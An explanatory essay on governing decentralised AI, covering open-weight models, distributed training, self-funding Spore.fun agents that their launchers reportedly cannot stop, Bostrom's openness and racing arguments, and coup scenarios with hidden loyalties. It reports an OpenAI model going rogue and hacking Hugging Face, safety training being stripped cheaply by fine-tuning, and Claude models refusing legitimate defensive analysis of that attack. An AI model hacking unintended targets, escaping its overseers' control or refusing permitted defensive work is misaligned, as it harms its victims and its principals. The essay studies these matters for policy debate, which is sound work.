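# Can decentralised AI be governed? The spread of AI capability, regulation and human control

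## What is a decentralised AI ecosystem, and what would governing it mean?

A decentralised AI ecosystem is one in which many independent parties hold, run and modify AI models, and no single company or government decides what all of those models do. In a centralised ecosystem, each powerful model stays on its developer's servers and everyone else uses it over the internet. Both arrangements exist in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their leading models without releasing them, while the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish strong models for anyone to download. Smaller projects train models on computers scattered among many owners, and a few experimenters have launched AI programs that pay for their own hosting. How far laws and safety measures can reach these systems depends first on what an AI model physically is.

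### A model is a file

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units, loosely inspired by neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a training program feeds the network examples and, when the network makes a mistake, adjusts the weights so that later attempts come out better. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold whatever the network has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming, without a programmer writing those abilities in by hand.

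The first and largest round of training takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. These chips and the processing time on them are called compute. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Changing a finished model costs far less. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can adapt a general model to medical images or undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. With efficient methods, it takes hours on a single high-end chip, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from the newsletter aicentral. In distillation, another shortcut, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student gains some of the teacher's ability.

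Nearly all the expense, then, goes into finding the right numbers. Once found, they can be stored in a file, which costs almost nothing to copy. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (for present purposes, weights), according to the model card *Kimi K3*. The programmer Simon Willison reported that the download was 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That is a little over half a byte per weight, because Moonshot AI stores the weights in a compressed four-bit format. The whole model would fit on a portable hard drive. When Willison (2026) wrote *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, seven providers were already selling access to K3 through one online marketplace, most of them at Moonshot AI's own price.

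Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run it, but the hardware needed varies widely. The listing for K3 names a Dell server with Nvidia data-centre chips as compatible. By contrast, OpenAI told reporters at the launch of gpt-oss-20b that the model runs on an ordinary personal computer (BusinessLIVE, *OpenAI releases first open-weight AI language models*, 2025).

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Open source is a stricter term because it also implies publishing the training data and code, which most developers withhold. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. The difference is clearest when a developer wants to withdraw a model. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its service, aicentral noted, every application that depended on them had to switch or break, whereas a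 company running a downloaded model on its own machines faces no such deadline. If an open-weight model is dangerous, Hugging Face can delete its listing, which Bengio and colleagues think deters casual misusers, but nobody can recall the copies people have already saved.

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. ChatGPT is a larger system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An AI agent is a model connected to tools and memory so it can carry out a task over many steps, such as searching for a supplier, comparing prices and placing an order. Engineers call the software around the model the harness, which includes the standing instructions, the list of permitted tools and the safety checks. A developer can rewrite the harness in an afternoon without changing the model's weights.

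### Six layers

An AI system has all these parts, so it can be centralised in one respect and dispersed in another. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) separates six layers and places real systems along each.

| Layer | What it settles | Centralised end | Decentralised end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Who holds the weights | Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners | Altered copies of open-weight models on Hugging Face |
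| Training | Who trains the model | Google's and Meta's own computing clusters | Covenant-72B, the joint product of contributors over the public internet |
| Compute | Where the model runs | Amazon's cloud | Akash, a market on which anyone can rent out chips |
| Harness | Who shapes the agent's behaviour | ChatGPT, where OpenAI sets the tools and limits | Spore.fun, where agents' settings mutate automatically |
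| Identity | Who stands behind the agent | A named operator with verified papers | No traceable person |
| Ownership | Who can override it | One user or company | Nobody |

Most systems fall between the ends. On the model layer alone, Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven grades of access, from models that outsiders cannot use, through chat applications and paid programming interfaces, to releases that include weights, data and code. A developer can also change how much access it gives. Meta had published the weights of its earlier Llama models, but when it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the model primarily for its own products, as Fortune (2026) reported. In October it released an open-weight version with 816 billion parameters, which can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks*. Meta could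 still close its future models, but it cannot withdraw the weights it has already released.

Training is much less evenly distributed. Prime Intellect, a start-up, ran part of the training of a 32-billion-parameter model on a network of machines that anyone could join, and Covenant-72B reached 72 billion parameters with 70 contributors. An opinion article, Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), treats the 72-billion run as the record and adds that in June 2026 a project named Pluralis ran training of an 8-billion-parameter model across thousands of mixed chips, some of them in gaming computers. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes the record in a press release, claiming a 107-billion-parameter run in July 2025. Both texts come from people with a cause or a product to promote. Even on 0G Labs' figure, Kimi K3 has about 26 times as many parameters.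 Parameter counts are a crude measure, since K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters at a time, but decentralised training has evidently worked so far at sizes well below those of the largest open-weight models, which single companies trained.

At the compute layer, a regulator can easily find the large cloud companies, but any scheme that monitors only data centres will miss a small desktop computer running a compressed 27-billion-parameter model. Markets such as Akash use software instead of contracts to match buyers and sellers of chip time, and the Phala network adds sealed areas inside the chip that even the machine's administrator cannot look into. Hu and Rong point out that this matters even if few systems run this way, because as long as the option exists and gets cheaper, an operator under pressure can move an agent off the big clouds.

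They also argue that partial decentralisation on several layers adds up, so that an agent can escape every point of intervention without being extreme on any one layer. This seems possible. But their diagram places systems on a line from "governable" to "ungovernable" for each layer, and a system's position on one layer determines less about how governable it is than the diagram suggests. K3's weights are about as public as weights can be, yet most people who use it will do so through a commercial host, because few own the hardware to run it. Moonshot AI's licence relies on this. Willison reports that a business that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially. A firm of that size can be identified and has assets it could lose in court.

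### Four things that go by one name

People who argue about decentralised AI often have different arrangements in mind, and the arrangements pose different problems.

One is competition among companies with closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their leading models closed, according to The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. Power is spread among several firms, which matters for politics and markets, but each firm can still change or shut down every copy of its model that it serves. A government that wants to impose a rule has only a few companies to deal with.

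When a developer releases a model's weights, copies spread but training stays with the developer. OpenAI trained its two gpt-oss models itself and published them in August 2025, its first open release since GPT-2 in 2019, while continuing to sell closed models of similar ability. A regulator can deal with one developer before a model is released, but afterwards nobody has a full list of who holds it or how they have changed it. Open-weight models are also capable; in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead.

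Decentralised training spreads the production of a model across many owners, who contribute machines to the run, and there may be no single owner who can halt it. The public does not necessarily get the resulting model. In March 2026, for example, 0G Labs was still promising to publish the weights of a retrained version of its model once the retraining was finished. Training can also be open without being decentralised. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run that anyone can follow live, with public code, experiments and logs. One foundation donated the compute, and an identifiable organisation is behind the run.

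Some AI agents are not run by any single party. Hu and Rong's main example is Spore.fun, a population of AI agents on the Phala network. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, uses the proceeds to pay for its compute, and produces modified offspring when the token's market value passes a threshold. Hu and Rong report five generations of offspring, and say that the people who launched the agents can no longer inspect them, seize their money or stop them. These details come from their own earlier study of the project and need independent confirmation. The agents still depend on people to buy the tokens and keep the chips switched on, but a Spore.fun agent may have no obvious person in charge of it, unlike an open-weight model on a laptop.

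### Governed, and under human control

Governance and human control of an AI system are easy to confuse. A system is governed when an authority's rules reach people who can change what it does. It is under human control when it does what the people running it intend, and they can correct it or stop it. A system can be under control even if those people have bad motives, as when a fraudster's model writes exactly the letters he wants.

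Hu and Rong list four assumptions behind ordinary regulation: that there is somebody identifiable to address, that their compliance can be detected, that an authority has jurisdiction over them, and that they can alter the system. The words "who can change what it does" are included because the fourth assumption can fail even when the other three hold. Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, pools cryptocurrency to hide who sent it to whom. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept processing transactions because its code was stored on the blockchain in a form nobody could edit. Hu and Rong argue that some AI agents may not have an identifiable person to address at all.

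In July 2026, OpenAI had governance without control. One of its models went "rogue", as The Standard put it, and hacked Hugging Face, which the company had not meant it to attack. OpenAI could still be governed, because it has known offices and named executives and runs its models on computers that it can switch off. Any government with a suitable rule could easily have found someone to enforce it against.

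AI can be under human control without being governed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses Meta's open-weight models to show how little a licence can do. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the models were allegedly put to Chinese military purposes anyway. If the allegation is true, the people running the models controlled them and could turn them off whenever they liked, but Meta could not enforce its rule. The example is imperfect because Beijing can give orders to its own army, so the models were ungoverned only in the sense that they were out of reach of Meta and the United States. A private person who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home is perhaps a clearer case. That person is subject to the laws of the country they live in, but no cloud company sees the work, so the authorities have little chance of finding out about it.

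Copying also affects control, because each holder of an open-weight model can stop their own copy but no one can stop every copy. A developer that finds a fault in the model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and Bengio and colleagues note that everybody who has built on the faulty version inherits the fault. The developer of a closed model can correct it for all users at once. Fine-tuning an open-weight model can also introduce new faults. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often failed to flag the changes.

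## Why do some people think that spreading AI makes it safer?

OpenAI now sells access to closed models, but it began in December 2015 as a non-profit whose founders wanted AI in as many hands as possible. In June that year, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk about the AI laboratory they were discussing. He said it should build the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", according to court documents collected in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. OpenAI's launch statement (2015) described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that ought to spread as broadly and evenly as possible. The press release reprinted that day in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) said "as is possible safely", but the page on OpenAI's website today omits "safely".

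In an exchange reprinted in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), the journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Elon Musk whether a Dr. Evil could also use their work. Altman replied that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and he expected many AIs to do the same. He argued that nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Elektor reported that Musk hoped AI would become an extension of each person, much as email and phone apps already are.

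Altman offered the same remedy for an AI that goes off the rails, which nobody controls, and for one that does exactly what Dr. Evil wants. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied within a week that the plan made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, because the main worry would then be who owned it. But if AI improved rapidly, or did not do what its owners intended, publishing the research would let the most careless developer in the world set the pace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this objection at greater length.

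### The letter of July 2026

The most prominent recent statement of the case is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 earlier that month, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had talked of sanctions over stolen American intellectual property, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories on the first day. The copy on Microsoft's website now lists about 270, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. Many have a financial interest in open models. For example, Nvidia sells the chips they run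 on, and Hugging Face distributes them.

Some supporters of open models acknowledge that once a developer has released a model's weights, those weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still think a ban would be the wrong response. They argue that open models keep power from collecting in a few hands, let outsiders find faults that a developer has missed, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. People on both sides tend to treat these three claims as one argument, though any one of them could be true even if the other two were false.

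### Power in a few hands

The letter treats concentration mostly as an economic problem. Customers get locked into one provider, prices stay high, and critical technology depends on a few companies, each of which is a single point of failure. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds the risk of regulatory capture, in which a few dominant firms shape the rules to keep out newcomers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about the state and sees open models as protection against government interference with access to information.

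Governments have dealt with monopolies before. Alexander gave the example of Windows. People feared that it would make Microsoft unstoppable, but Apple and Google later overtook it. He argued that if a company started to become as strong as a government, the government would notice and step in long before it got there.

His reply doesn't help much if the people seizing power are already in the government, or run a company that the government depends on. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines that possibility and makes the strongest case for fearing concentration. Anyone trying to seize a country today needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to carry out orders, and fails if enough of them refuse. Once AI systems can do those jobs, a small group can seize power without their cooperation.

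Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could staff the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. An executive at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the armed forces later adopt. Or a few people at a leading developer could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design that nobody else could match. These scenarios involve systems more capable than those of 2025, and there was no actual attempt to study. But the mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't require the AI to malfunction. A leader who replaced his generals with AI would also have to trust it completely, which would give a badly controlled system its own chance to take power.

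It is less clear that publishing weights is the answer. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, checks for hidden loyalties, and sharing capabilities among several independent parties. A legislature, a court and a few rival companies could use the same systems as the executive without everyone else having access.

Open release can make AI safer in this way only if the public models are strong enough to act as a counterweight to the closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the closed models' lead at less than a year. That is small for most commercial purposes, but it might be large for a group planning to use the newest system before anyone else has a similar one.

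The holders also need hardware. Someone who has K3 on a portable drive but no data centre cannot do much with it, while a company with a hundred thousand chips can run many copies of the same public file. OpenAI's founders faced a version of this problem. According to OpenAI (2024), they had realised by early 2017 that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person in every area, would take vast amounts of compute and billions of dollars a year. Sharing the research freely would not have given individuals that money.

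### Finding faults

Open-source programmers have a saying that many eyes make all bugs shallow, meaning that when anyone can read a program's code, somebody will spot the mistakes. The letter's signatories point out that software built this way now supports most of the internet, and they expect the same openness to make AI safer. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) tested the comparison on Meta's Llama models and found that it only partly holds.

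The argument that spreading AI makes it safer is strongest for testing. An outsider with the weights can run a model as often as they like, look for biased or dangerous answers, record the numbers passing through the network, and publish the results without asking permission. The developer of a closed model decides who may examine it and how closely, and can keep its own findings private, so outsiders mostly have to trust its safety claims.

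Explaining a fault is harder. A programmer who finds a bug in source code can often trace it to its cause, because people write source code for other people to read, but a model's weights are billions of numbers with no comments. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that uses the word "delve" too often. An outside researcher can notice this and guess that the training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but cannot check the guess without the training data, which Meta did not release. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the data from the weights either, because training discards much of the detail.

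Repairing open-weight models is also a problem. Intel and AMD both write improvements to Linux, the open-source operating system, so that it runs well on their chips, and Linux's maintainers merge these changes into the version everyone uses. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight models have no equivalent, because a contributor cannot predict what else a change to the weights will alter. They also doubt that outsiders can take such a model in a truly new direction, as Apple did when it built its Darwin operating system on open-source code. They say a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

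That somewhat understates what people do with weights. For instance, Nvidia made a smaller, faster version of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and other firms have used it for serious work. But Nvidia could compress the model without knowing why it behaves as it does. Outsiders who can test a model's safety training can also remove it, for less than $200 according to Nobel and colleagues.

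The open-source record is therefore better evidence for projects such as Marin, whose developers publish their code, experiments and training logs, than for K3 or Llama. Outsiders can also scrutinise a system without its full release. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an early essay, proposed deciding separately whether to release each part of a system. A developer might publish the code that sets an AI's objective, so that the public could judge that objective, and withhold the code that makes the AI good at pursuing it. A company could also share its weights with independent researchers under contract. The weakness is that the company would choose the researchers unless a law took away that choice.

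### Arming the defenders

Finally, the signatories argue that because cyberattackers already use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. This assumes that attackers will get capable models whatever American companies do, that closed services cannot meet defenders' needs, and that defenders will make good use of the models they download.

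Hugging Face's experience supports the assumption about closed services. When its staff tried to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude models refused much of the work because their safety guardrails did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. According to Brookings, the staff then made progress with Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2. One incident is not enough to show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

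Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, has tried to avoid that question for technology in general. Fortune (2023) reported that in late 2023 he published a 10,000-word essay responding to a techno-optimist manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He called his alternative d/acc, for "defensive acceleration", though the d can also mean decentralised or differential. The cryptocurrency site Unchained quoted his complaint that other camps had too many plans that "involve giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

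A year later, Buterin (2025) argued again in *d/acc* that people should speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and favour those that spread power rather than hand it to an elite who decide for everyone else. He wants defence to look like democratic Switzerland, not the lords and castles of the Middle Ages. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines, healthier indoor air and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to one another's posts.

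Clean air is easy to defend on these terms because it is hard to use as a weapon. A general-purpose AI model fits them less well. The same model can find a security hole for someone who wants to patch it and for someone who wants to break in, so it may spread power without being defensive. A heading in Buterin's original essay, *My techno-optimism*, describes AI as fundamentally different from other technology and worth being "uniquely careful" about. He shares the signatories' fear of concentrated power, but d/acc is not an argument for publishing every model.

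### How OpenAI's practice changed

OpenAI's founders began to qualify their plan within weeks of announcing it. On 2 January 2016 the research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about an article that raised the same worry as Alexander's. If AI could leap ahead suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He concluded that it would make sense "to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from the finished technology, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". VentureBeat quoted a fuller version of the email, in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, for recruitment.

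OpenAI had changed what it meant to distribute. An early mission page, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, promised to spread the benefits of AGI as widely as possible, which is different from spreading AGI itself. By March 2024 OpenAI was citing the free version of its service, with hundreds of millions of users, as evidence of broad access. That access is valuable, but OpenAI can change the model, raise the price or close an account. In 2015 Altman had wanted many independent AIs that could hold a dangerous one in check, and giving people access to a single company's service doesn't create them.

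Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). In its defence, OpenAI published the emails, which show that Musk had accepted the retreat from openness early on, but his acceptance doesn't prove that the original argument was wrong.

In August 2025 OpenAI partly returned to open releases when it published the weights of its two gpt-oss language models. It had not signed the open letter when it appeared the following July (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Altman posted that he was "glad to see this", and the company soon added its name (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) includes it among the 32 signatories. Signing required little of OpenAI, because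 the letter asks the government to leave developers free to publish weights and does not commit any developer to publishing its own.

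## Why did Nick Bostrom argue that dispersing AI does not guarantee a good outcome?

OpenAI's founders expected that if many people had AI, they would keep dangerous people and systems in check. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, doubted that wide access would necessarily have this effect. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he examined what greater openness among developers would do. He thought openness would probably do good in the short run and that some kinds would remain beneficial, and he did not advocate secrecy. But he argued that close to the arrival of very advanced AI, openness could leave even a careful developer with no time to take precautions.

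### Two problems

Bostrom defines the control problem as how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good. He had in mind systems that match human ability, or "superintelligent" ones that far exceed it.

Solving the control problem doesn't solve the political problem, or vice versa. If a dictator's AI obeys him perfectly, he has no control problem, but everyone else has a serious political one. A well-meaning charity has a control problem but not a political one if its AI pursues something the charity never asked for. Handing out copies mainly affects the political problem, because it changes who holds power. If nobody knows how to control a system, giving it to a thousand owners doesn't help any of them control it. Altman hoped that many AIs would restrain a rogue one,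 which assumes that most of them already do what people want. Bostrom pointed out that AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw.

### How openness tightens the race

Bostrom used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely. He found little wrong with it in the near term, because code costs almost nothing to copy and releasing it lets more people use it. He expected faster progress to bring economic benefits that outweighed the harms, though he listed military uses and surveillance among the things to watch.

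Over the longer run, openness might bring advanced AI sooner. That would leave less time to solve the control problem, especially since safety researchers already publish most of their work and so would gain less from greater openness than other AI researchers would. But almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and people alive now might benefit enormously if superintelligence came in time for them. Bostrom gave neither point much weight because he expected slightly more openness to shift the date only modestly.

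Bostrom worried much more about how close the competitors would be to one another. Developers differ in their algorithms, data and compute. If they all publish their algorithms, one of those differences disappears and the leader's advantage shrinks. In the slides for his talk *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom suggested that the leader might be a couple of years ahead in a world with little openness, a few months ahead in a very open one, and not ahead at all if everyone shared everything. He put question marks after the first two figures, which were guesses.

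A lead gives a developer time to work on controlling its AI. Suppose engineers can install part of the control mechanism only once the rest of the AI is finished, and building and testing that part takes six months. A developer who is two years ahead can do the work and still be first, but one who is three months ahead has to choose between finishing it and keeping the lead. A lead also helps when a control method makes the AI perform worse. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can run the safe version without being overtaken while looking for something better. And if there are many competitors near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

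How much this matters depends on how much a developer gains by being first. Alexander described a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in AI's abilities. In that case, a few months could decide who shapes the future, and a developer who paused might never get another chance. If progress is gradual, a developer who pauses loses customers for a while but can catch up, and a careless rival's system isn't powerful enough to decide anything permanently. Bostrom's argument is then much weaker, although commercial pressure would still discourage pausing.

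Secrecy also helps the leader less than the argument might suggest. Bostrom observed that ideas spread when staff change jobs, so closed developers who hire from the same pool of researchers may end up with similar capabilities anyway. And a developer with a two-year lead could use the time to build new products.

Bostrom's list of things a developer might share doesn't include trained weights, which fit his argument only in part. A rival can't learn how to train a better model just by having Kimi K3's weights, as it might from a full account of Moonshot AI's methods. But rivals can fine-tune the weights or distil from them, so a release like K3 probably does narrow the gap, though by less than publishing the full methods would.

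### Who gains power

Bostrom quoted and accepted Musk's argument that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but he was less sure who would gain instead.

If everyone has the algorithms, the developers with the most chips have the advantage. Chips cost money, and governments can control them to some extent, so power after the arrival of advanced AI would roughly follow wealth and power before it. But if hardware is plentiful and only one last insight is missing, openness would help a small group, since its members could add their own ideas to everyone else's published ones. Bostrom did not know which situation would arise. The cost of training a leading system today suggests that hardware is the main constraint, in which case openness would spread power among large companies and states more than among ordinary people. Someone who trusts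 elected governments more than an AI laboratory might still prefer that.

Bostrom also thought openness would make a "singleton" less likely, his term for a world with a single coordinated decision-making body at the highest level that can settle global disputes. It could be a democratic federation or a tyranny. He saw the lack of a singleton as a disadvantage because a world of many independent powers may be unable to stop an arms race or keep a cheap, devastating weapon from becoming widely available. Readers who think a global authority would probably be a tyranny will see the same effect as a benefit.

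Bostrom judged these political effects negative overall for anyone trying to minimise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. He added in a note that someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably judge otherwise. A future civilisation might be so rich that a small share of its resources would be nearly as good for a person as a large one, and far better than nothing. Someone with that view has reason to want a close race with many winners, even at some extra risk. Part of the disagreement about dispersal is therefore about whose lives count, which evidence about AI cannot settle.

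### What he wanted developers to share

Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much about other things. A team can fool itself about the safety of its AI more easily than about its ability, because it finds out at once if the system can't do a task, while an unsafe system may behave well for a long time. Outsiders may spot what the team has missed because they don't share its hopes. They may also care more about safety relative to performance, since everyone benefits from safety while the developer keeps the profits from performance. Bostrom acknowledged that outsiders might dilute the standards of an unusually conscientious team, but he noted that most teams will think this description fits them.

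He also welcomed openness about a project's goals and who governs it. Rivals have less reason to cut corners if they believe they will share in the benefits whoever wins. He suggested that developers could make promises to share the benefits more believable by holding stock in one another or running joint projects.

The benefits and risks of openness about capabilities were more evenly balanced. If the public knows what AI can do and what is coming, governments and others can prepare. But competitors also learn how close they are, which could make them race harder.

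The effect of sharing science and source code depended on timing. Ideas published long before the critical stage would have spread by then anyway, so publishing them early has little downside. A developer could therefore be open at first and close up later. The slides describe this as "openness for now", followed by a stage in which trusted leading groups pool their research and hold back dangerous methods until it is safe to share them. But Bostrom objected that a developer that can close whenever it chooses hasn't credibly promised to share anything, and preventing a monopoly was one of the main reasons for openness. OpenAI's retreat from its early promise of openness is an example.

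Bostrom's verdict was mixed because each problem had considerations on both sides that he could not measure. He leaned against publishing the most advanced methods near the end of the race, but in favour of letting outsiders examine safety work and plans throughout. This is close to Krakovna's part-by-part approach.

### A model of the race

Bostrom had already helped to put the racing argument into mathematics in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

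Suppose one team has skill 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, while another has skill 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.3. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.3. The less skilled team wins because it took fewer precautions, and the world faces a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

A team's choice depends on how it values the possible outcomes. It values its own project's success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and when *e* = 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

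Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, so that they all choose the same *s*. Imagine that one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *se*, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But it has also made its AI more dangerous, which costs it something in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those are one in *n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. The team stops trimming when gain and cost are equal:

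*s* = µ / (*en*)

When µ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. More teams are dangerous in this model because a team faces the extra danger from trimming safety only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. Trimming still improves its odds by the same amount, however many rivals it has. With µ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chances fall to 0 and 60 per cent.

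When the teams know every team's skill, the leader can work out the highest safety level it can maintain without being overtaken. That level is its lead in skill divided by the enmity. If the leader goes above it, the second team will overtake by cutting its own safety. Bostrom's later point about small leads is illustrated by a leader 0.2 ahead of its rival at full enmity, which can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, leaving an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

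Knowledge turns out to be harmful in a way that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. For µ = 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team has reason to gamble if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is right behind it, but no particular reason if it doesn't know how skilled it or its rivals are. It is always safest for teams to know no one's skill, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own skill or everyone's varies, and knowing everyone's can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

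Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five than among two.

Openness would put more teams in contention and bring their skills closer together, and it could give them more information about one another. Each of these changes mostly raises the risk. But Armstrong and his co-authors also list sharing discoveries as a way to reduce enmity. With µ = 1 and no information, going from two teams to five leaves the risk at 50 per cent if enmity also drops from 1 to 0.4. Openness that built real trust between rivals could therefore leave the risk unchanged or even lower it. The paper gives no estimates of enmity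 or µ for actual developers, so we can't tell from the model whether it would.

The model also leaves out a good deal. It assumes a single race with one winner, in which precautions always slow a team down. In an online discussion, *AI arms race*, a reader objected that a team may need some safety for its AI to be effective at all. This is a fair point about everyday faults, since few customers will keep an assistant that deletes their files. It is less reassuring about faults that appear only once a system is powerful enough to do great harm, because customers won't have had the chance to complain about them. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Without one, the model describes what teams do when no outside authority sets a minimum level of safety, so it supports setting a minimum as much as it supports reducing the number of teams.

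### The unilateralist's curse

The teams in that model cut corners because each wants to beat the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described a problem that arises even if everyone means well. Several people can each take a step that affects all of them, and each decides independently whether it would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the good. Since it takes only one person to act, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for the whole group.

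"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Releasing a model's weights has the same structure, because a single release is enough and nobody can recall the copies. Suppose several developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging the danger and publishing it. With five developers, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41 per cent. With 20 developers, it is 88 per cent. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of developers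 and *p* is the chance that any one of them makes the mistake.

The 10 per cent figure is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. If each developer had a 1 per cent chance of making the mistake, 20 developers would produce a release 18 per cent of the time. Better testing can therefore offset a lot of dispersal, but not an unlimited amount, because the chance of a release approaches 100 per cent as *n* grows.

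The multiplication also assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent, but developers read the same research and may run the same safety tests. If they all always reached the same verdict, the chance of a release would stay at 10 per cent, whether there were five of them or 500. The true chance is presumably between that and the figure for independent mistakes. For instance, if developers shared a common judgement half the time and judged separately the other half, the chance of a release would be about 25 per cent with five developers and 49 per cent with 20.

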